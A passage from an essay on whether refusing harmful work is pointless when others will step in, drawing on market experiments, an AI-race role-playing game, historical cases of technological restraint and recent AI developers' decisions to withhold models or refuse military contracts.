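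One version of the market limited each trader to one sale and another to three, so a trader who held back reduced the total. A third had no limit, so any trader could supply or buy everything, and a sale that one person turned down was open to all the others. In this third market, where traders were replaceable, 83% of them tried to make the €0.20 sales, compared with 16% and 32% in the markets with limits. Only 9% of the people in the market without a limit would cancel a first donation for €0.20 when deciding alone.

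A few greedy traders alone could have produced this result, so Ziegler and colleagues formed groups only of people with moderate concern for the charity. These groups still made 99.8% of the possible sales. The researchers then changed what traders believed about each other by showing them results from an earlier session. Some saw a session in which many people had kept trading, and others saw one in which nobody had. At the first point where this information differed, 70% of the traders whose turn it was to make offers did so if they had seen the session with continued trading, compared with 44% if they had seen the one without. The rules and profits were the same for both groups, so this is good evidence that believing others will trade if they don't leads people to take part.

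Traders who had been in markets with several sales each also underestimated how much their peers cared about the charity. AI executives could make a similar mistake if they judge their rivals' concern for safety by how fast those rivals build.

Removing the worst trader from such a market does little good if others are ready to step in. For this reason, Ziegler and colleagues doubt that dissolving Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, will end the opioid crisis. A cap on each trader worked much better. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to limit every developer rather than keep out one reckless company.

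### Whether norms weaken the excuse

Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, ran experiments in which a competitor might make a deal if the first person turned it down. They concluded that their data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear social norm limits the effect of the excuse that someone else will do it anyway. The 2017 working paper of the same title reported more firmly that people didn't use the excuse where a norm condemned the selfish act, but did where there was no such norm.

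If that is right, a shared view among AI developers that some products are unacceptable could stop some of them from building those products, even when each expects a rival to do so. But the evidence from the UNICEF markets suggests otherwise. Of 1,022 participants, 841 rated keeping €1 at the cost of a €1.50 donation as socially inappropriate, and one wrote afterwards that the selfishness had almost made them cry. People who had been in the uncapped market disapproved of such trades about as much as people from the capped ones, but had made them anyway.

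Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide Enron's losses, described the same gap between how people act and how they judge the act. Falk and colleagues quote him as saying that if he had refused, the company would have found another finance chief, "but that doesn't excuse it."

These results may be compatible if disapproval works only when it has consequences. The UNICEF traders were anonymous and couldn't punish each other. Ziegler and colleagues mention another experiment, with a large non-student sample, in which traders often punished immoral deals when they could. AI companies are not anonymous, and their employees can resign or talk to journalists, which should make norms more effective than they were among the traders. But companies have billions of dollars at stake, while the traders had a few cents. There is less evidence that norms restrain people than that the excuse weakens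 their restraint.

The small stakes and student samples are reasons for caution about all these numbers. The mice also differed from most victims, because laboratories had bred them for research, found them unsuitable and would have killed them all without the experiment. Participants learned this only after choosing.

A larger gap between the experiments and the vacuum argument is that the replacement in the laboratory did exactly the same harm as the person replaced, so nobody could claim to be protecting the mice from somebody worse. Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, made that kind of claim in October 2016, when he told Parliament that if Britain stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia, other Western countries would supply the arms "with nothing like the same compunctions". A person who believes this has a moral reason to take part as well as an excuse, so the vacuum argument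 might draw in more people than the laboratory version did. The experiments don't measure that, and they can't show whether a given company would be replaced, because the researchers decided in advance how replacement worked.

### Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Four teams usually play, two as governments (the United States and China) and two as technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and which AI research to fund, and it can keep either choice secret. If a team reaches the most advanced AI, a dice roll determines whether the system is safe, with odds that depend on what happened earlier in the game.

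Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had eight to twelve players. Players included staff of AI companies (in four games), think tanks and other nonprofits (in seven), and insurers (in two), as well as many students. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

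The paper describes races as the normal course of play but gives no count of them. When all research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. In most games governments also competed through their companies, by funding them or buying from them, and in a large minority the two states raced directly. Companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it a low priority in their own research. The link between open research and racing fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams take more risks when they know their position in the race. However, secrecy also caused problems in the game, since spying was common and some teams signed agreements to slow down and then carried on in private.

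Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, and a single failure meant a bad ending for everyone. This illustrates Carlsmith's point that two attempts to make AI safe can fail separately. In some games the losing side attacked the other to stop it from using its system.

Cooperation was rare without pressure from above, and usually came when a government took over or partnered with a company. Between states, the best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time, and then signed a treaty with strict inspections. The facilitators came to think that such a treaty often also had to guarantee that each side would keep its political system. Deals drafted hurriedly near the end often collapsed, sometimes into cyberattacks or war. Even a sound treaty didn't guarantee safety,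 because the game typically still ended with a dice roll.

The games also bear on when to make rules. Governments mostly reacted to problems after companies had caused them, and most players showed little awareness that early choices would limit later ones. This favours trying to influence governance early. But in some games a government acted strongly on AI safety in the first few turns and then moved on to other goals, so early action was not enough unless it was sustained.

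These lessons depend heavily on the people who ran the games. Three facilitators helped design *Intelligence Rising*, decided on the spot whether players' moves succeeded, and co-wrote the paper. They acknowledge pushing the stories in particular directions. They also built the game so that companies would race ahead and cause trouble unless governments acted first, so the finding that companies outpaced governments partly reflects the rules. The facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and wrote a report for the client after about a quarter of them, so much of the evidence comes from their memory.

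The choice of players is harder to interpret. Groups mostly heard of the game by word of mouth, and five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people already worry about AI. Such players may have raced because they expected the game to be about a race. But they also knew more than most people about why racing is dangerous, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues still saw races in most games. The players had no real company or election to lose, so the games are more useful for suggesting how an agreement might fail than for predicting how often real agreements would fail.

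## Historical cases of early restraint and early rules

In the laboratory experiments, the researchers decided in advance whether someone else would do the harm, but people who hold back a real technology have to guess. Historians can sometimes check afterwards whether they guessed right.

### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. If a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, the reaction would multiply and might power a factory or a bomb. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), an article based on the physicists' papers, describes how Szilard tried to restrict dangerous results to trusted laboratories. In 1935 he warned the head of physics at Oxford that people would think it too early to act until it was too late, the same dilemma Collingridge described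 in his book 45 years later.

The matter became urgent in January 1939, when Szilard learned that neutrons split uranium. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant preparing for it. Fermi reluctantly agreed to follow the majority. By early April, Szilard's group also had promises of help from leading British physicists and a laboratory in Washington. Under the plan, authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

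Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused the Columbia group's request to wait before publishing. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, needed published results to raise money for nuclear power, and doubted that anyone could keep private copies from reaching Germany. He also expected others to publish if he didn't. His team believed that physicists everywhere were working on the problem, but the only other group Weart found doing a similar experiment at the time was the one at Columbia.

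The mistake was understandable, because an American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington laboratory had already made the French team's discovery. Szilard's approach to Joliot was also weak. In *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. By Weart's account, the letter was more tentative and said that a cable would follow if the New York physicists agreed on anything, but no cable came for almost two months.

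On 22 April 1939, Frédéric Joliot's team in France published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and some of them wrote to the British and German governments. Joliot had published because he thought the secret would come out anyway, but his decision helped reveal it.

A second attempt to keep fission research out of print succeeded in 1940. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold one that predicted the element later named plutonium. In June two Berkeley physicists published a closely related result, and colleagues as far away as Britain objected to its publication. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then set up a committee to read fission papers before journals printed them, and within weeks it controlled what American physicists published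 on the subject. The government took no part, and the country was still at peace. It helped that France was falling to the German army and that Breit needed to persuade only a few editors and laboratory heads.

The effect of the secrecy is less clear. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that a reactor could use graphite, and he kept the figure secret at a colleague's request. Weart thought that publishing it might have changed the course of the war, because German physicists wrongly rejected graphite and depended on scarce heavy water. However, *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) reports that the German measurement was correct for German graphite, which had more impurities. Fermi's figure might still have led the Germans to look for purer graphite, but they had done almost nothing when the Berkeley paper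 pointed them towards plutonium.

### The German bomb and Rotblat's departure

Szilard also helped start the American bomb project, because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. That same month Albert Speer, Hitler's munitions minister, became convinced that trying to build a bomb was futile.

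Popp and colleagues put the wartime budget of the German nuclear programme at about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. They conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme. In their view, a uranium bomb was out of reach, and even an all-out effort begun by mid-1940 could barely have produced a few plutonium bombs. The historian Mark Walker agrees that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort a bomb required, but thinks its scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had.

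The fear of a Nazi bomb was reasonable at first. German chemists had discovered fission, and the country still had excellent physicists. Even a small chance of a Nazi bomb might have justified the Allied project. If a Nazi bomb would have done twenty times the harm of an Allied one, and the project caused no other harm, building would have reduced expected harm as long as the chance of a Nazi bomb was above 5%.

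The argument for building the bomb before Germany did became harder to defend as evidence came in. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German work was not making meaningful progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1944 that he could not treat this as final while doubts remained. That November, an Allied mission searching captured laboratories reported that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. The project continued, and in August 1945 the United States used its bombs on Japan, which was not close to having one, although many of the people who made the weapon had meant it as a deterrent.

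The race also helped a later rival, the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had examined German publications for Britain and found little to worry about, later worked at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory and passed its designs to the Soviets.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left in December 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he published in 1985, he explained that he no longer had a reason to be there once he knew the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He asked others why they had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought the majority had no moral scruples about the work.

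Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues that the British partly pushed him out, as Wellerstein (2012) reports in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. They were in a dispute with Groves over French scientists, and removing everyone who wasn't British from their team would simplify matters. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish nationality. He may well have had a moral reason to leave when his superiors were glad to let him.

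Rotblat's departure did not noticeably slow the work. Glover would have looked for side effects, such as colleagues following his example, but the head of intelligence at Los Alamos forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

### Biological weapons after 1969

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. His advisers thought that germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and that further American work might show poorer countries how to make them. Britain had proposed a treaty banning germ weapons in 1968, and Nixon endorsed the principles of the British draft in his announcement. American and Soviet negotiators later removed the draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspections.

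The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, it had decided at the end of 1971 to massively expand its own biological weapons programme. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, some of which could start producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. The first defector from the programme reached Britain only in October 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

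This case fits the vacuum argument less well than it first appears to. A more careful country withdrew and a less careful one expanded, but the Soviet programme dated from 1928, so it was not filling a place the Americans had left. The case would support the argument only if there were evidence that the programme would have been smaller had the Americans carried on, and what historians know of the Soviet decision suggests the opposite.

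Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives a large role to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership. Ovchinnikov saw that Soviet biology was far behind the West's and probably concluded that military money was the quickest way to catch up. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov could argue convincingly that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to make new weapons. An active American programme would have strengthened that argument and given Soviet scientists more to copy. Leitenberg found that nearly all their later lines of research were recognisable in the American programme before 1969. The Soviet General Staff had other worries, including American missiles and clashes on the Chinese border. The official papers on the decision are still secret, so nobody can say how much each reason mattered.

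The FBI and the Army had been feeding false information about weapons research to Soviet intelligence since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent passed on messages falsely indicating that the American programme was continuing in secret. The deception lasted until 1971. According to Bangor Daily News (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested in a history published that year that it may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work. Leitenberg wrote two years later that it had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Both claims could be true if the deception influenced how much anthrax the Soviets made, but not whether they had a programme.

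The United States seems to have lost little by giving up the weapons. It still had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet delivery systems could not reach any American state except Alaska. Europe and China were more exposed. An AI company that stopped building frontier models would usually have no equivalent to fall back on.

### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate to a new United Nations commission, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to control them. He opened by telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Joshua Williams, Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage the dangerous parts of the atomic industry, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment for violations. The United States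 would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the bombs destroyed first and the controls settled later. The two sides were still arguing when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about later technologies. They found that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens humanity's existence, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". American and Soviet conduct fits this description. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific within six weeks of Baruch's speech, and in August 1946 it passed a law that stopped it from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain. Stalin had ordered a crash programme a year earlier, and many historians doubt that he would have accepted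 any plan that let inspectors in. Each side could cite the other's behaviour as a reason not to be the first to show restraint.

It is hard to see how proposing the plan later would have helped, because after 1949 a second country had bombs to give up. Part of the idea survived in a weaker form in the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Los Alamos National Laboratory also credits the plan with influencing nuclear safeguards. An early proposal can therefore shape later rules even if nobody adopts it at the time.

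### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he held off after colleagues objected. In July 1974, with no evidence that anyone had been harmed, he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments that most worried the signers, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics.

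As far as anyone knows, civilian laboratories complied. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated risk, including sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines for the research it funded. The agency could change them without a vote in Congress, and it began loosening them within three years as evidence of safety accumulated.

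Commercial pressure came just after the pause. Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique, was two months old when the guidelines appeared. In 1977 a university team in San Francisco, competing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier before the agency had certified it. The breach became public, and senators questioned the researchers about it. Nobody knows whether scientists would have kept to the 1974 pause if companies had already been competing to sell insulin.

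No known civilian laboratory used the pause to get ahead. Soviet weapons scientists were secretly starting to use the same techniques, but they would have done so whether or not Berg's colleagues paused.

Participants and historians disagree about what Asilomar achieved. Berg thought it had earned the public's trust. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it because he thought the dangers were imaginary. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright criticised the organisers for reducing a wide debate to laboratory safety and leaving out germ warfare, an omission that looks worse now that the Soviet programme is public. Watson's complaint depends on hindsight, because nobody knew in 1974 how large the danger was, and seven months was a short delay for finding out more.

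### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978. The British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to decide, among other things, what scientists could do with human embryos in the laboratory. Many people feared that researchers would grow embryos to ever later stages, and scientists feared a complete ban. In 1984 the committee recommended allowing research under licence for up to 14 days after fertilisation, around the time when the first trace of the future spine appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Warnock also valued having a number that anyone could check. Three of the sixteen members opposed all research on embryos.

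The government did not legislate for six years, and others tried to fill the gap. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research. It failed only because its opponents used up the time available. Medical bodies then set up a voluntary licensing authority, which applied the 14-day limit without a law, and scientists and patients campaigned to change MPs' minds. In April 1990, days after doctors in London reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested for inherited disease, the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow embryo research.

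Delay helped the researchers because a law passed in 1985 would probably have been a ban. During the delay, they also had Warnock's proposal to defend and a voluntary system that let them show it could work. The case fits klevanoff's advice to publish proposals early better than Flynn's advice to hold them back.

The limit was also easy to accept, because for decades nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for 14 days. Two teams came close in 2016 and stopped because of the rule. Once it began to prevent experiments, scientists pressed to change it. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its absolute ban on going past 14 days, and in late 2024 Britain's regulator proposed a 28-day limit. By then more than a dozen countries had adopted the original limit, so British scientists had not simply lost the work to less careful scientists elsewhere.

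### What made restraint hold

| Case | Who had to agree | Could others see cheating? | Commercial pressure | Ease of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939–40 | A few laboratories and journals | Publication yes, secret work no | Some, from hopes for nuclear power | Easy |
| German bomb | Nobody tried for an agreement | No | None | Hard once the project was under way |
| Biological weapons | Chiefly two governments | Hardly, without inspections | Little | Hard, by treaty |
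| Baruch Plan | Chiefly two governments | Only with inspectors | Little at the time | Hard, by treaty |
| Recombinant DNA | A small field of civilian laboratories | Often, through papers and colleagues | Little in 1974, strong by 1977 | Easy, by agency guideline |
| Embryo research | One parliament, then clinics and laboratories | Usually, through licences | Limited | Moderate, by statute |

Having few parties to an agreement helped less than one might expect. Dozens of biology laboratories kept to a pause, but two governments could not make a ban on germ weapons work. The biologists published their results, employed students who talked about the work, and depended on funders who could punish them, while Soviet weapons laboratories had none of these checks.

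Rivals may not notice even a large facility. By the end of the war, the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used close to 1% of American electricity, yet Popp and colleagues write that German intelligence apparently had no idea how large the project was. Satellites would make such a site much easier to find today, but would not necessarily reveal what happens inside it.

The rules were easy to revise, which probably helped the biologists agree, since anyone who thought them too strict could expect to argue for looser ones later. That can't be the full explanation, because Szilard's 1939 scheme would have been just as easy to abandon, and Joliot still refused.

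### Where the vacuum argument was right

In the Soviet case, the vacuum argument was right that a ruthless rival would continue whatever the Americans did, but this did not mean that stopping made the danger worse. The argument held up better in British politics, where a government that did not act on Warnock's report nearly ended up with Powell's ban.

The argument that worse actors will fill the gap was wrong about Germany after 1942, and mostly wrong about the physicists whom Joliot expected to publish before him. In both cases, a belief in rivals led people to do what they feared the rivals would do. Ovchinnikov's argument about American genetic weapons may have had the same effect. Governments can also trust a rival too much, as Western governments did when they signed a germ weapons treaty with the Soviet Union, which was already planning to break it. But the United States had already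 given up its germ weapons for its own reasons, so it lost less from being deceived than if it had disarmed only in exchange for a Soviet promise.

How often restraint worked in these six cases is a poor guide to its chances with AI. People remember the cases because something dramatic happened or a rule became famous, and failures of restraint that drew little attention are much harder to find. The cases are also not independent, since three concern the atomic bomb and the Soviet weapons scientists used the techniques that the biologists at Asilomar were discussing.

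AI also differs from all of these cases. Training a frontier model costs far more than a recombinant DNA experiment did in 1974, which should reduce the number of developers who have to agree. But those developers already sell their models, whereas Berg's colleagues paused before there was an industry, and the atomic bomb had no private customers. The 14-day limit was law for about 26 years before researchers could grow embryos for close to that long, while a rule for AI might start to bind, or become obsolete, within months. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* adds that atomic bombs had destroyed cities before governments discussed controlling them, and that future technologies may give no such demonstration beforehand. Even after that demonstration, and with far fewer bombs than exist now, the United States and the Soviet Union,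 the two governments that mattered most, failed to agree in 1946, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that the United States and China will agree on AI.

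## AI developers that declined work or held back products

Since 2018, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each refused a contract or withheld a finished model from the public. Their decisions are more like the choices frontier developers face now than those made in fission or embryo research. Journalists and the companies have published enough to show who took the companies' place and roughly how soon, but nobody can know what would have happened if they had gone ahead.

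### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but declined to release the full model. The company said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared malicious uses and would publish only a much smaller version, as an experiment in responsible disclosure. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the main fears were fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

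By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. None of them had published a full-size copy, but that month two master's students at Brown University released one. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost of the computing, which Google supplied, at about $50,000 and notes that the students had never worked on language models. It argues that many other people could do the same, and that defenders needed such models to counter machine-written text. OpenAI's refusal therefore kept a full-size GPT-2 off the internet for about six months.

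Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. In *Addendum*, he admitted he had botched his tests and that his model was probably less dangerous than the smallest one OpenAI had already released. Some of the other replications may also have been weaker than they sounded.

The students' release does not appear to have done harm by OpenAI's own standard. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse when it published the full model, although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse on public forums, but they attributed this to the press attention that followed the announcement and thought the people involved had little technical skill.

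OpenAI had also guessed wrong about some of the dangers. By the time it published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, its next model, often in ways it hadn't expected to be common, such as spam for dubious medical products. This fits Gans's model of learning through use better than the idea that a developer can discover the main harms by waiting.

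Jack Clark, who worked on the release and later co-founded Anthropic, came to doubt the decision to withhold GPT-2. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that the predicted misuses arrived, but mostly years later and with much better systems. He suspected that withholding the model had led to more copies, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. One of his examples was GROVER, a model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Five years earlier, he and his co-authors had cited GROVER's makers as researchers who copied OpenAI's caution. Both descriptions could be true, since a team can build a rival model in response to a refusal and still release it in stages.

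Opinion was also divided at the time. According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers thought the copies had made the refusal pointless, while Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI called it a useful experiment. Hugging Face held back some of its own models, and the start-up AI21 released only a small one. Later companies did not always keep control of their models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI offered its image generator through a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the model later, but somebody leaked it after 12 days.

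Better communication might have gained more time. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that OpenAI had not known before the announcement whether or how quickly other laboratories would build something similar. The Brown students tried several times to ask GPT-2's developers technical questions and got no answer.

### Project Maven

Google began work in late 2017 on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. When the press revealed this in March 2018, several employees resigned. About 4,000 people signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. Executives had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) found that the company expected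 it to grow to $250 million a year.

Work on Maven continued without a visible break. In an email that The Intercept (2019) obtained, a Google vice-president wrote that another technology company would take over and run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service. Google had helped with the handover. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, writes that the military kept Google's algorithms. Another firm maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that firm and ended its Maven work. Data Center Dynamics reported that Microsoft started on the project in 2019 and earned $30 million, and that Amazon started in 2020 and earned $20 million.

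Palantir, a data-analysis company, gained the most. Its software became the Maven Smart System, which helped American officers pass Ukraine as many as 267 possible targets in a day. NATO bought its own version in 2025, and American forces reportedly used the system in the 2026 war with Iran. According to records Poulson examined, the Pentagon certified Palantir as the only possible supplier.

The Google employees had asked their company to stay out of warfare technology, and Maven, the project they objected to, is now far more involved in warfare than it was in 2018. This doesn't show that their protest made things worse. Microsoft was in Maven from early on and Palantir joined in 2018, before Google left, so Google's departure may have changed little apart from which companies were paid. The terms of the other companies' work are mostly secret.

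One member of the Maven team thinks the refusal did cause a delay. He argued that ten Afghan civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if resistance at Google had not held back AI for drone cameras. His claim depends on the software recognising them as civilians. More than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, and nobody has shown how much sooner it would have improved with Google's help.

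Google also published principles in 2018 that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that breaks international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025. Two Google executives explained that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies should support national security (Fortune, 2025). This is the argument that worse actors will fill the gap, applied to countries instead of companies. That July, the Pentagon announced AI deals with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

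### The chatbots that Google and Anthropic kept back

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google and Anthropic already had similar chatbots. Google had demonstrated LaMDA in May 2021 but let the public try only narrow versions. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had built a chatbot at Google, left in 2021 over the company's decision to hold it back. They founded Character.AI, which opened to the public two months before ChatGPT. Parents have since sued Character.AI over the suicides of teenagers who used it. Google announced its Bard chatbot ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared and opened it to the public in March 2023, a week after Anthropic released Claude.

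The two companies gave different reasons for their choices. Google's leaders told staff in December 2022 that a company of its size had more reputation to lose from a chatbot's mistakes than a start-up did. Pichai said in 2025 that the product had not been good enough for Google to release. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, said the company had been too scared of chatbots saying dumb things. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had started to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and public models had narrowed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he suspected waiting had been right, but that the answer was not clear-cut.

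Only Anthropic held back to avoid a race, and the race started anyway. Its restraint may have delayed the race by about half a year, though that estimate is generous because a chatbot from a little-known start-up might not have attracted the attention that ChatGPT did. The New York Times reported in early 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried ChatGPT out partly because they worried that rivals would release chatbots first. Like Joliot in 1939, they acted on a guess about competitors, and at least one of OpenAI's competitors was deliberately waiting. Anthropic had made no public promise to hold back, so its decision could hardly have reassured them.

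### Anthropic's two limits on military use

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified American networks, and it held a $200 million Pentagon contract. By Anthropic's account, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy and six months later demanded it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

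On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. In early March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic puts the lost business at billions of dollars, CNA reported in *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

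OpenAI stepped in shortly after the break, signing a contract for classified systems in February, according to Host (2026) in *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings*. That means it signed no later than the day after Trump's announcement. Google signed two months later. xAI also has a classified contract, and by late April the Pentagon was relying heavily on all three companies, as Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) noted.

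Google first proposed terms that would have barred its AI from domestic surveillance, and from autonomous weapons without human involvement, but it accepted much weaker ones. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* describes a contract for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the system "is not intended for" these two uses without appropriate human oversight, but Google cannot veto the government's decisions and must help adjust its safety filters on request. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thinks the phrase "is not intended for" has no legal force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center says "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily mean that a person approves each strike.

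OpenAI says it kept full control of its safety systems, which would be a stronger protection. But government records that Biddle (2026) obtained for *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* show that the military, at least at some point, wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

Google's limits are clearly weaker than the two that Anthropic insisted on. But Anthropic could not have kept those two by staying, because the Pentagon was no longer offering them. If Anthropic had given in, the Pentagon would have had the same freedom with Claude as it now has with Google's models. By refusing, Anthropic lost the money and the chance to influence officials from the inside. There is no public evidence that the military has used any company's model for fully autonomous killing or mass surveillance. Classified work might not produce such evidence, however,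 and more than 600 Google employees gave this as a reason to refuse the contract altogether.

Google signed the contract the same day those employees sent their letter. In 2018, a staff protest had been enough to end a much smaller contract. The new letter had fewer signatures, and two rivals had already agreed to similar work, which made it easier to tell the protesters that refusing would achieve nothing.

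### The court rulings

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had designated the company under two laws. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge in California struck down one designation. The law behind that designation covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and the judge found that it did not apply to a supplier that openly enforced limits in its contract. The judge also found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

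On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law covers anyone who may "manipulate" how a product works, and the majority thought that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from defence work but does not ban the company from working for the rest of the government.

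Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the judges on 18 November to deny the request. If the decision stands, other suppliers will have a new reason not to build their own limits into models they sell to the Pentagon. Anthropic argues that the majority's reading could cover almost every government contractor. Anthropic's refusal, which was meant to protect two limits, may therefore have made such limits riskier for the next company, although the government might have won the same power in a later dispute.

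### Claude Mythos and the hacking danger

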